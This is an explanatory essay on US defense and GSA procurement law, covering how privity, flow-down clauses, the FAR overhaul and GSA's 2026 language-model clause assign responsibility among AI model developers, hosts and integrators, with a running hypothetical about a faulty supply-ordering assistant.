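# Who answers for an AI system built on another firm's model: what defense contracting law says

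## The firms between a model and its user

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that other firms build products on. The firm that trains it, the developer, licenses it or sells access to it. A second firm, the integrator, builds a system around the model and delivers the system to a customer. When the customer is a government agency and the system misbehaves, it is often unclear which firm had to prevent the failure, test for it, report it or pay for it. Defense contracting has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because the firm that sells the military an aircraft or a ship makes only part of it. In 2010 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cited estimates that subcontractors did 60 to 70 percent of the work on defense contracts.

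AI suppliers form a similar web. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to record who supplies whom, and found about 9,700 organizations. They describe a network more than a chain, since one firm often holds several roles. OpenAI, for example, does research, sells models and runs a chatbot. They also argue that responsibility and liability fragment when many organizations produce a system together. Their map can show that two firms have a deal, but it misses many private deals that don't appear in public documents.

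### From training to use

In an invented example, an agency pays an integrator $20 million for an assistant that files supply orders, and the integrator pays a developer $400,000 a year for access to the model. After the developer updates the model, the assistant files wrong orders and the agency loses $3 million, seven and a half times the developer's yearly fee.

The first firm is the developer, which trains the model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The developer knows what data went into training, chooses how to test the result, and decides when to release a new version. Some failures are easiest for the developer to prevent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, gives the example of an agent (an AI system that takes actions) that might reproduce sensitive training data. Changing the model prevents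 this more reliably than having every downstream firm add its own safeguard. But the developer may know little about any one use. Unless told, it doesn't know that a customer is using the model to order spare parts, or what a correct order looks like.

A model also needs a host, the firm that runs it on computers. The host may be the developer, the integrator or a cloud company, and *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI* (2025) treats hosting as a role separate from creating a model or using it. Requests and answers pass through the host's machines. Within the limits of its contracts, the host can log them, block some of them, cut off a user or choose which version of the model to run.

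OpenAI's description of its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon illustrates how much control a developer can keep over its model when it controls the hosting. According to Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the company says that deployment is cloud-only, that it retains control of access and monitoring, and that it can run and update classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses. A developer gives up most of this control when it hands over a copy of the weights for someone else to run. Updates then reach the user only when the new host installs them, so in the supply-order example, whether the update could have come as a surprise depends partly on who hosted the model.

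The integrator turns the model into a product. It writes standing instructions that accompany every request and connects a store of documents, such as a parts catalogue, from which the system retrieves relevant passages. It gives the model tools, which are functions the model can call, for example to submit an order. It may also filter inputs and outputs, or train the model further on its own examples. The integrator can inspect and change all of these additions, but if it only rents the model, it sees only what the developer chooses to publish about the model's inner workings. The integrator's customers see even less. In *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing*, the law firm Loeb & Loeb warns customers that their audit rights often do not extend to model providers.

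The agency, last in the chain, sees the finished orders and eventually their consequences. It can decide which data the assistant may reach and whether a person must approve each order. How much else it can change depends on the product. Users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, can change little. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites one official who said the portal had no API access, meaning no interface through which other software could call a model. The official could not build agents with the portal or connect it to an inbox.

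Knowledge of a risk may not pass down these layers even when everyone behaves decently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons. Firms keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality, or they do not realize that they have created a risk. The risk may also arise only where different firms' technologies meet, so that no single firm created it. The supply-order failure could easily be of this last kind. The new model may be better than the old one on every test the developer ran and still misread instructions that the integrator wrote for the old one.

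### Three ways to buy a model

What the government can demand of each firm depends on who signed a contract with whom. In a direct sale, the developer is the prime contractor, meaning it holds the contract with the government. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced such awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Cloud companies can also hold their own agreements. Amazon Web Services was one of the seven companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 deals (PYMNTS, *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*).

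In the supply-order example, by contrast, the integrator is the prime contractor and buys the model on commercial terms. Anthropic's model Claude reached military users this way, inside Palantir's Maven system. Two agreements then govern one product. As Tillipman points out, the terms that matter in the field may be in the commercial agreement between integrator and developer, with different rights and remedies from those the government negotiated.

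The government can also obtain the model itself and give an integrator access to it, much as it might supply an engine to a vehicle builder. GenAI.mil comes close to this arrangement. The Pentagon planned the portal for more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors, and by the end of August 2026 it offered Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. A contractor's employee can therefore use a model that the government obtained. But an integrator needs an API to build a product on a model, and the official quoted above said the portal had none.

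One developer can be part of more than one of these arrangements at once. Anthropic had its own agreement with the Pentagon while Palantir was delivering Claude inside Maven. Knowing that the government has a contract with the developer is therefore little help in deciding who answers for a failure unless one also knows which system failed.

### The rules behind the contract

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most US government buying, and the Pentagon adds its own supplement, the DFARS. Together they provide standard clauses and a process for resolving disputes, which settle many questions that the negotiators of a FAR contract never discussed.

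Both are being rewritten. In 2025 the FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, began posting new model text for each part of the FAR. Nearly all agencies have adopted it through class deviations, which authorize departures from acquisition rules for a whole group of contracts without formal rulemaking first. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, counted eight of twelve planned rulemakings under way by September 2026, with no date for final rules. For now, the published code can differ from the text that officials apply. For instance, under the Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 42*, military contracting officers have used a new version of the part on contract administration since March 16, 2026.

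Part 12 of the FAR sets fewer requirements for commercial products and services, on the principle that the government should buy what the public buys, on similar terms. Access to a model that the developer also sells to ordinary businesses would normally qualify as commercial. Wiley expects the proposed changes to Part 12, which would reduce the requirements further, to be among those that affect contractors most.

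"Other transaction" agreements fall outside this system. The name means that the agreement is not a standard procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. *Other Transactions*, from the Defense Acquisition University, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, describes two main kinds, one for research and one for prototypes. A pilot that puts commercial technology to a new defense use can count as a prototype. The university's guide *Prototype Other Transactions* lists several ways to qualify. One is significant participation by a "nontraditional" contractor, roughly a firm that has done no defense work under full federal cost accounting in the past year. Many AI developers would presumably meet that definition.

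The Department of Defense (2023) stated in the Federal Register that neither the FAR nor the DFARS applies to these agreements. Some laws still apply, including fiscal law and the Procurement Integrity Act. The Contract Disputes Act, which sets the usual procedure for disputes between contractors and the government, does not, though Tillipman notes that the parties may write a similar procedure into the agreement. Most duties that matter after a malfunction, such as a duty to report it, likewise exist only if the parties negotiate them.

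OpenAI's $200 million award in 2025 was a prototype other transaction, DefenseScoop reported, and Tillipman describes Anthropic's award as another. Outsiders often cannot tell which rules apply. OpenAI, for example, announced its 2026 agreement without saying what kind of instrument it was. The rules can also change when a project moves from prototype to production. The government may make that move without a new competition if it competed the prototype award, provided for production in the agreement and judged the prototype a success. It can then use either another agreement of the same kind or an ordinary FAR contract.

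### Privity

Privity is the direct contractual relationship that a party normally needs to enforce a contract. In the supply-order example, the agency has privity with the integrator, and the integrator has privity with the developer, but the agency has none with the developer. The agency can therefore seek to recover its $3 million under a contract only from the integrator.

The rule also favors the government by making the prime contractor responsible for its subcontracts. GAO explained in its 2010 study that the prime contractor has this responsibility because the government has no direct contract with a subcontractor. Under the rewritten Part 42, published as *FAR Overhaul*, the prime contractor is still responsible for managing its subcontracts, and the government normally reviews only how well it does so. Officials may look further when, for example, the success of the prime contract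 is in danger.

A prime contractor may remain responsible for a supplier even when the government chose that supplier. Bradley's *Government Does Not Warrant Performance of Specified Sources* (2023) discusses a decision of the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for disputes over defense contracts. The government had named the only permitted supplier, but the board held the prime contractor as responsible for that supplier as for any other, provided the supplier was capable of the work.

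Heavy government involvement does not create privity either. In the Federal Circuit's *Wolf Creek Railroad LLC v. US* (2025), a railroad company rented space at an Army ammunition plant from the contractor that ran it. The Army's contract with that contractor addressed the cost of ending such tenancies, and the Army had directed the contractor to put FAR clauses into the tenant's agreement, a practice known as flow-down. When the plant closed and the tenancy ended, the railroad sued the Army and lost because the two had no contract with each other. Jack and Schrier (2026), in *Privity Required*, note a narrow exception for a prime contractor that acts as the government's purchasing agent under a contract that makes the government directly liable for the price. *Wolf Creek* is not binding precedent, and it concerns a claim up the chain, from a tenant to the Army. A government claim down the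 chain, against a developer, meets the same obstacle because the government has no contract with the developer.

Calling the developer a subcontractor would not make the government a party to the developer's agreement, though the label can affect which duties the prime contractor must pass on. Schwabe's *Part 44* (2025) reproduces the published code's definition of a subcontractor, which predates the overhaul and covers any firm that furnishes supplies or services to or for a prime contractor. That definition seems broad enough to include a company that sells model access.

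Privity also affects what officials learn during a contract. In the six weapon programs that GAO studied, officials avoided giving subcontractors direct instructions because they feared the government would become liable for the results. They relied on weekly calls and on updates whose content the prime contractor largely chose. An agency that asked a developer directly to bring back the old model would have the same worry about liability, though six programs from 2010 are weak evidence about software in 2026.

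*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* calls it "doctrinally incoherent" to hold one member of a supply chain responsible for a jointly produced outcome. Procurement law does roughly that by making the prime contractor answer to the government for the whole system, but the contractor can then pursue its suppliers under its own contracts with them. The arrangement works as long as those contracts let the contractor recover enough of its losses. If it can recover only the price of a $400,000 subscription, it will bear most of a $3 million loss itself.

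A developer that sells directly to the government has privity with it, but only for what their agreement covers. Privity governs contract claims, while claims for negligence or under a statute rest on other grounds.

### What it means to answer for a system

"Answering for" a system can mean having to prevent a failure, test for it, report it or pay for it. In the supply-order example, these duties fall on different firms.

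All three parties had some power to prevent the loss. The developer could have given notice of the update or kept the old version available. The integrator could have stayed on the old version, if the host allowed it, or added a check to stop implausible orders. The agency could have required a signature before any order went out. The developer can run general tests on the new model but has no supply orders to try it on. The integrator has those orders but will test the model on them only if it learns that the model has changed.

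The agency may well notice a problem first, when the wrong parts arrive. The developer might have heard similar complaints from other customers a week earlier, but no contract obliges it to report them to the agency. *Regulating AI Agents* warns about this sort of gap between duty and control, citing software providers that have pushed risk management onto end users.

The contracts determine who pays, regardless of who was in the best position to act. The agency can claim against the integrator under their $20 million contract, and the integrator can then claim against the developer under whatever terms came with access to the model.

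## How contract duties pass from prime contractor to supplier

An agreement for access to a model can include terms sought by the government or the integrator as well as the developer's own. The government can require the integrator to include particular duties in its agreements with suppliers, and the integrator can ask for more on its own initiative. Both practices are called flow-down. Because the agency has no contract claim against the developer, flow-down is the main way to ensure that the integrator has one.

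### From one contract to the next

A contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, inserts the clauses that the regulations prescribe for that kind of purchase into the prime contract. Some clauses bind only the prime contractor. Others also require it to place the same duty in its subcontracts, often with conditions. For commercial suppliers, the Federal Acquisition Regulation lists these duties in clause 52.244-6, *Subcontracts for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025). The published version requires the business ethics clause only in subcontracts that exceed a set price and last more than 120 days.

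The prime contractor then writes the duty into the supplier's agreement and changes the names of the parties. Honeywell's *Supplemental Provisions Under Fixed Price U.S. Government Contracts for Commercial Products* (2026) incorporates clauses by reference and provides that "Contractor" means the supplier unless otherwise specified. A supplier bound by the ethics clause must still disclose fraud to the agency's inspector general, so replacing every mention of the government with the prime contractor's name would send those disclosures to the wrong party. Clause 52.244-6 must itself go into subcontracts, so the same process applies to the supplier's own suppliers.

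The prime contractor remains responsible for a duty after passing it to a supplier. Some contracts require a contracting officer's consent before the prime contractor places certain subcontracts. Under the FAR Council's model text for Part 44 (2025), that consent does not relieve the contractor of any responsibility for performing the contract, unless the consent specifically says otherwise. Flow-down also does not create privity, a direct contractual relationship, between the government and the supplier. If the prime contractor leaves a clause out of the subcontract, the supplier normally owes nothing under it.

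A large defense contractor that leaves required clauses out of its subcontracts risks more than a single breach of contract. Since February 2026, the Department of War's (formerly the Department of Defense's) *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 44* has prescribed a clause on contractors' purchasing systems. Those systems must put all flow-down clauses into the applicable subcontracts, along with any others "needed to carry out the requirements of the prime contract." Officials can disapprove a deficient system and, under some contracts, withhold payments. The full clause applies mainly to cost-reimbursement and similar contracts, so an integrator with one fixed-price contract for an AI supply assistant might never encounter it.

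### Clauses that a prime contractor adds for itself

In *Mandatory FAR Flow Down Clauses and Best Practices*, a set of training slides, Rizzo and Dixon (2024) separate mandatory flow-downs from recommended ones, which they call "gap filling" because they address differences between what the prime contractor has promised the government and what suppliers have promised the prime contractor. Termination is a common case, since the government can usually end a contract for its own convenience. If the agency ended the $20 million supply contract after four months and the integrator had promised the developer a full year's fee, the integrator would owe $400,000 for a model it no longer needed and would have to seek the unused part in its settlement with the agency. A matching right to terminate the developer's agreement would close the gap, but no regulation obliges the developer to grant one.

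Prime contractors differ in how much they ask of suppliers. Under Honeywell's terms, if a listed clause differs from the version in the latest prime contract, the prime contract's version applies, so the supplier accepts wording it may not have seen. Textron Systems (2026) asks less of commercial suppliers, applying only the mandatory flow-downs and certain listed FAR clauses. A developer would presumably find Textron's approach easier to accept, but it leaves Textron to manage the gaps between what it owes under the prime contract and what the supplier owes it.

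### The short list for commercial suppliers

Congress and the regulators have tried, with mixed success, to keep commercial suppliers from becoming subject to all of procurement law, because a firm that sells mostly to the public may refuse government work that requires a separate compliance department. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2025), an industry association, counted four mandatory flow-down clauses for commercial subcontracts in 1995 and 27 in January 2025.

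The FAR overhaul changed more than the numbering in clause 52.244-6, so an integrator that copies its list of clauses from the published code will have the wrong list. The model text of September 2025 has a table of 21 clauses, not counting alternate versions, on matters such as business ethics, human trafficking, the employment of veterans, privacy training and the use of US-flag ships. A Department of Energy notice, *PF 2025-68 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 44* (2025), records two later revisions to the table. The first, on April 2, 2026, corrected the numbers of two security clauses, and the second, on April 28, carried out an executive order on diversity programs.

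No clause in that table requires a supplier to test a model, give notice of an update or pay for a wrong order. The ethics clause comes closest to a duty to report, but it concerns fraud and crime, so it does not apply just because a developer's new model misreads a parts catalogue. Some defense clauses, including the one on cyber incidents, apply to commercial suppliers through their own flow-down paragraphs.

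The published clause lets prime contractors add "a minimal number of additional clauses" to satisfy their own obligations, but the overhaul also removed that permission. Under the new text, contracting officers are not to make a contractor apply any unlisted clause to its commercial suppliers. For defense contracts, the Department of War's deviation also restricts the contractor itself, which may not put the terms of a FAR or DFARS clause into a commercial subcontract at any tier unless the FAR lists allow it or, for a DFARS clause, that clause provides for it.

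That restriction seems to leave the integrator free to bargain in its own words. A promise of 30 days' notice before a model update, for example, is an ordinary commercial term not copied from any regulation. It is less clear whether the integrator could paraphrase an unlisted FAR clause, because the deviation forbids including the clause's "terms," which could mean its wording or its substance.

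### Sections 1821 and 1824

In December 2025 Congress added its own limits in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1821 rewrote the part of the U.S. Code titled *Relationship of Other Provisions of Law to Procurement of Commercial Products*. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that the DFARS formerly had to list the defense laws and clauses that did not apply to commercial purchases, and must now list the defense clauses that may apply. A clause missing from the list is now excluded, whereas before it tended to stay in force.

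Section 1824 limits which clauses the Secretary of Defense may require in commercial subcontracts. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on required flowdown of contract clauses to subcontractors providing commercial products*, a clause must be on the required lists or fall under a short set of exceptions, which include laws on foreign sourcing, certain semiconductors and Chinese military companies. Congress can add exceptions only through a statute that refers to the section and expressly overrides it. A future AI testing law that simply addressed "defense contractors" would not be enough to make the Pentagon's commercial suppliers accept a testing clause.

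According to Briefing Papers, the limit in section 1824 covers only subcontracts signed after the Pentagon publishes the new lists in the DFARS. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* contains tables of provisions and clauses for commercial purchases, but its covering memorandum cites two executive orders and a budget-office memorandum as its basis, not section 1821. To rely on section 1824, a developer would have to show that the required lists were published before it signed its subcontract.

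Section 1824 also limits only what the Pentagon may demand. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes it as a ban on designating unlisted clauses as mandatory flow-downs. The Pentagon can still require the integrator to deliver a result, such as advance notice of every model change, and leave the integrator to find a supplier whose terms make that possible.

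### Subcontractor or ordinary vendor

All of these rules apply to subcontracts. The FAR's definition of a subcontractor, in Part 44, is broad and expressly includes a "vendor." This weakens the argument a developer might make that it has not signed a subcontract because it sells the same access to thousands of customers. Schwabe's comparison of the old and new texts shows that the overhaul left the definition unchanged.

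The same part defines a subcontract more narrowly, as a contract to furnish supplies or services "for performance of a prime contract or a subcontract." The developer has a better argument under this definition. If the integrator bought its subscription two years before it won the supply contract and uses it for every customer, it arguably did not buy the subscription to perform any one customer's contract.

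The defense statute makes that argument an express exclusion. For the list of defense clauses that may apply to commercial subcontracts, it defines "subcontract" to exclude agreements for products or services "intended for use in the performance of multiple contracts" and "not identifiable to any particular contract." A related provision from 2016 excluded only "commodities," which describes physical goods better than access to a model, while "products or services" plainly can cover a subscription.

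In the supply-order example, the answer may depend on how the integrator set up its account. One company-wide subscription, shared by a hospital, a bank and the agency, looks like the excluded kind of agreement. A separate account on a government cloud, opened for this contract and billed to it, looks like a subcontract. Cases in between are difficult because the integrator can usually tag each request to a model with the project that sent it, whereas nobody can say which contract a bolt in a shared bin belongs to. The statute's wording does not settle whether such tagging makes the service "identifiable" to a contract or whether only the purchase counts.

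Under section 1824, the Secretary may not require any clause in "other supply agreements," apart from the same exceptions. Briefing Papers points out that the act refers to a definition of that term that does not exist. The term most likely means the agreements that the statute excludes from "subcontract." If so, a shared subscription would not need even the FAR clauses that ordinary commercial subcontracts carry, but FAR clause 52.244-6 has no matching exception. The Pentagon had already postponed defining "subcontract" once, leaving it to a separate rulemaking when it revised its rules on commercial clauses in the Federal Register (2023).

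If a prime contractor resells another firm's commercial product without adding value, this section of the statute gives no authority to waive laws or clauses for the subcontract directly below it. That limit may cover a company that passes on model access under its own invoice, but not an integrator that builds a working supply assistant, which has clearly added value.

### Clauses that nobody wrote down

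If a contracting officer leaves out a clause that the regulations require, a court may treat it as part of the contract anyway under the Christian doctrine. The doctrine is named after *G.L. Christian and Associates v. United States*, a 1963 decision of the Court of Claims. The Army had cancelled a housing project at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and the contractor sued for the profits it would have earned. The contract lacked the standard clause allowing termination for the government's convenience, under which a contractor cannot recover such profits. The court read the clause into the contract because the procurement regulations, which had the force of law, required it.

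Under later decisions, a court can read a missing clause into a contract only if the clause is mandatory and expresses a significant or deeply ingrained part of procurement policy. In *K-Con v. Secretary of the Army* (2018), the Federal Circuit found that the bond clauses for construction contracts met both conditions, although the Army had used a form meant for commercial items. A requirement that an agency invented for one AI contract would meet neither. The overhaul's new clauses rest on class deviations while the older versions remain in the published code, so a court asked to supply a missing clause would have to decide which version the law required.

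The doctrine mostly applies only to the prime contract. It exists because officials cannot waive the law by forgetting a clause, and because firms dealing with the government are expected to know the rules that bind those officials. But no official signs the agreement between an integrator and a developer, and state contract law normally governs it. In *Energy Labs v. Edwards Engineering* (2015), a federal district court in Illinois declined to use the doctrine to read a domestic-purchase requirement into a supplier's agreement. A regulation can expressly add a clause that the parties left out, as the Labor Department's rules on veterans' employment do for covered subcontracts, but such provisions are exceptions.

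An integrator can end up with a duty that the model's developer does not share. If a court reads a missing clause into the prime contract, the clause's flow-down paragraph presumably comes with it. The integrator would then have had a duty to pass the clause on to the developer, even though the developer never agreed to it.

### Claims that travel up the chain

The government can also cause losses. Suppose the agency orders work to stop for two months, and the developer has reserved $50,000 of computing capacity that it cannot resell. The developer has no privity with the government, so it cannot bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. It needs the integrator to sponsor the claim by submitting it as its own. For claims above $100,000, the integrator must also certify that the claim is made in good faith and that the supporting data are accurate to the best of its knowledge. An integrator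 that hopes for a renewal may be reluctant to sponsor a claim against the agency.

The Severin doctrine limits what the integrator may recover from the government for its supplier's losses. In *Severin v. United States* (1943), a building contractor sued the government over delays and included a subcontractor's losses in its claim. The subcontract had freed the contractor from liability for government-caused delays. The Court of Claims denied recovery for the subcontractor's losses because the contractor had neither paid the subcontractor nor owed it anything, and so had lost nothing itself. Later courts have read the rule narrowly. The government must show that the subcontract completely releases the prime contractor, and a promise to pay the subcontractor whatever the prime contractor recovers is enough to preserve the claim.

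A carelessly written protective clause can therefore defeat its purpose. If the integrator persuaded the developer to waive all claims arising from government action, the waiver would protect the integrator but could also give the government a complete defense. A developer that insists on its own standard terms could lose the $50,000 in the same way if those terms don't provide for the integrator's customer, the government.

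The published FAR acknowledged these arrangements, instructing contracting officers not to refuse consent to a subcontract merely because it gave the subcontractor an "indirect appeal," a right to pursue the prime contractor's appeal or have the prime contractor pursue it. Schwabe's comparison shows that the overhaul deleted this passage. The deletion does not prohibit indirect appeals, but it leaves the parties with less official guidance on writing them. When a subcontract needs consent, the officer still may not approve one that obliges the officer to deal directly with the subcontractor or binds the government to the result of an arbitration between the two firms.

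### When the developer will not change its terms

There is a good case for applying this system to AI. The agency can hold one firm to account without having to work out whether the model, the instructions or the parts catalogue caused a wrong order. The integrator chose the model, knows what a correct order looks like and can include the risk in its price. If one developer's terms are too harsh, the integrator can try another.

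The case assumes that the prime contractor can bargain with its supplier. An aircraft manufacturer often can, because a firm that makes landing gear for one type of aircraft has few other buyers. A developer with a large commercial business has less reason to rewrite its terms for a customer paying $400,000 a year. Competition between developers helps the integrator somewhat, but switching models means retesting the assistant, and the rival's terms may be no better. A very large integrator may get better terms than a small one.

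Mandatory flow-down can make up for a prime contractor's weak bargaining power. When every prime contractor must ask for the same clause, a developer cannot avoid it by selling to a more lenient one. It must accept the clause, argue that it is not a subcontractor or give up the business. The short list for commercial suppliers removes that leverage for every duty not on the list. Defenders of the list can argue that developers might well give up the business, leaving the military with older or weaker models. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, has by contrast written flow-down terms into its clause for language models.

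Suppose the agency's contract requires the integrator to give 30 days' notice of any model change and to keep the old version running in the meantime. The developer's standard terms let it replace the model at any time, and it refuses to amend them. The contracting officer cannot require the integrator to pass the notice duty on to the developer, because no listed clause covers it, but the officer can hold the integrator to its own promise. If the integrator signs both agreements and an unannounced update leads to $3 million of wrong orders, the developer's refusal will not excuse the integrator. The integrator also cannot recover from the developer for failing to give notice, because the developer never promised any.

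The integrator has its best chance of avoiding this before it signs. It could look for a host that will keep a fixed version available throughout the contract, or run a model whose weights it can store itself. Either choice might cost more or mean using a weaker model. The integrator could also ask the agency to replace the notice duty with one it can meet on its own, such as running 500 past orders through the assistant every night and halting new orders if the results shift. That would catch many bad updates within a day, though the agency would lose its 30 days to prepare.

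## The GSA clause for language models, from first draft to final text

The General Services Administration (GSA) is a civilian agency that runs standing contracts from which much of the government orders goods and services. During 2026 it wrote clause 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation, for contracts that involve large language models, and twice changed who would carry the duties. The March draft made the prime contractor responsible for every firm behind the AI system. The June draft gave each kind of firm duties to match its role. The final text, which GSA announced on September 28 and put into effect on October 19, extends only to suppliers that handle government data.

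The clause can also matter to military buyers. The March draft covered any entity entitled to buy through GSA, and Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, expected it to apply across GSA's governmentwide contracts. Suppose the agency in the supply-order example bought its $20 million assistant with an order under one of those contracts.

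### March: the prime contractor answers for everyone

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), recognized two kinds of firm. The "Contractor" held the contract with GSA. A "Service Provider" was any other firm that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system, whether or not it counted as a subcontractor. The model's developer and a cloud company that hosted the model would both have been service providers. One sentence made the contractor responsible for the service provider's adherence to the clause. It set no standard of care, so a contractor would have been responsible even if it had chosen its developer carefully.

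Many of the duties in the draft fell on "the Contractor and Service Provider" together. But under the draft's definition, a service provider was not a party to the contract and so lacked privity with the government. The draft also had no flow-down paragraph requiring the contractor to write these duties into its suppliers' agreements. The closest provision was a requirement to ensure that any new service provider adhered to the clause. The draft did override conflicting terms in the service provider's commercial agreements. That would have settled which terms applied between the agency and the integrator, but the developer could still have held the integrator to the terms the two had signed.

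The March draft prohibited the AI system from refusing to produce an output based on the contractor's or service provider's "discretionary policies," though GSA would not require anyone to retrain a model. The draft also gave the government a license to use the system for any lawful government purpose, wording similar to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy. If the developer's usage policy led the model to decline a task, the integrator would have been in breach and could have cured the breach only by persuading the developer to allow the task or by changing models.

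The draft's main rule on model behavior required the contractor to make "commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles, which call for truthful answers to factual questions and political neutrality. The principles implement a July 2025 executive order on ideological bias in models that the government buys. If the agency ended the contract because the contractor had broken these principles, the contractor owed the reasonable costs of decommissioning the system, with no upper limit. An assistant that ordered the wrong parts would probably not have triggered that liability, because misreading a catalogue is neither partisan nor an untruthful answer to a question.

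The contractor had to use reasonable effort to give the government access to a successor model before retiring the old one, for 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. It had to report any change that materially weakened safeguards or performance within seven days of identifying it. The parties to an individual order could agree to rewrite these terms, but not the sentence that made the contractor responsible for its service providers.

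GSA planned to add the draft clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts, through a periodic update called Refresh 31. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA had moved the clause to the following update and extended the comment period to April 3. Some complaints concerned the draft's ban on any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of firms that sell commercial products and services to the government, pointed out that American companies also rely on overseas developers and open-source components.

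### June: a clause for each role

GSA published its second draft on June 17 under the title *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). This draft applied only where a language model would process government data. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and uses incidental to the main purchase. It also replaced the March ban on foreign components with a duty to maximize the use of models under US control.

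GSA borrowed four supply-chain roles from a risk-management framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes them. The developer and the integrator have roughly their usual meanings, and the operator is the host. The service provider, now a much narrower term than in March, delivers the finished application to government users. Each role had a companion clause that the prime contractor was to include in the agreements of suppliers in that role.

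A firm with several roles received a clause for each. A developer that ran its own model for the supply assistant would have had two, one as developer and one as operator. This is more complicated than the March approach, but it assigns each duty to a firm that can perform it.

The prime contractor's duty became due diligence in choosing and overseeing these firms. As Letson and colleagues explain, it had to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours if it knew that any of them had not followed the clause. It could show compliance through flow-down or by collecting attestations, which are suppliers' statements that they have implemented the requirements. An attestation is easier to get from a developer that refuses to amend its standard terms, but it gives weaker protection. A developer can truthfully attest in January to how its service works and then change the service in March, when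 a flow-down clause would still bind it.

The June draft also required 30 days' written notice before any planned material change, including replacing a model. An integrator could give that notice only if the developer told it about the change in time. Emergency changes required immediate notice, and the draft kept the seven-day rule for harmful changes.

The revised neutrality rule barred contractors from embedding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents or system prompts (standing instructions). Letson and colleagues noted that the prime contractor or integrator often sets the prompts and chooses the documents. The rule therefore covered the integrator's work as well as the developer's.

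GSA left the ban on refusals largely unchanged from March, according to Letson and colleagues, but narrowed the government's license from any lawful purpose to the work defined in the contract. The ban was among the most important terms in the draft for a developer with a strict usage policy.

### The comments

Among other questions, GSA asked the public whether it had defined the roles clearly and whether readers understood how to implement the flow-down clauses. It received more than 75 comments over the summer. The most detailed objection from integrators appears in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Coalition argued that most contractors integrate or use another firm's model and have neither the technical access nor the bargaining power to make the developer comply. The draft would nonetheless have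 required them to certify, within 30 days of award, whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies, which developers typically do not tell their customers.

The Coalition also objected to the order of precedence. GSA had placed the clause in the top tier of the contract, above the contractor's commercial terms. The Coalition wrote that this placement gave the contractor no means of getting information from a developer but exposed it to liability for not having it. It asked for a safe harbor that would protect a contractor from liability if it failed to comply because a model provider refused to change its terms, disclose proprietary information or cooperate. It also wanted a standard of commercially reasonable efforts for anything the contractor had to obtain from the provider.

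The safe harbor would have hurt the agency, because the developer's refusal would have excused the only firm the agency has a contract with. It would also have given an integrator less reason to look for a more cooperative developer. The efforts standard is easier to defend, because an agency could still argue that a reasonable integrator would have asked for better terms or chosen another developer.

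Open-weight models, which anyone can download, caused a different difficulty. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, called the flow-down duties for developers of these models unworkable (PSC, 2026). An integrator may download such a model without negotiating with anyone, so there is nobody to accept a companion clause. In a comment, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, proposed a different dividing line: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (quoted in Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

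Others wanted larger changes. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), a report on reactions to the final text. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to revise the flow-down terms and recognize that developers and government customers share responsibility for how a model behaves.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, focused on which data the clause should protect. At GSA's listening session in July, she proposed asking whether a record is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this from many records together even if no single record reveals it.

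### The final text

GSA dropped the four roles and their companion clauses. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause now covers purchases of language models, chatbots, agents and similar products in which the model is a material feature and government data is an input or output. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. The prime contractor must flow the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model that processes government data for the purchased product. A new definition limits "subcontractor" to a firm that supplies the prime contractor or another subcontractor in connection with the contract and that "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data."

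The change-notice terms are easiest to follow in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a commentary that recommends parts of the clause to private buyers. The table compares the three versions.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with duties | Prime contractor, which also answers for every "service provider" | Prime contractor, and developers, operators, integrators and service providers through four companion clauses | Prime contractor, and subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
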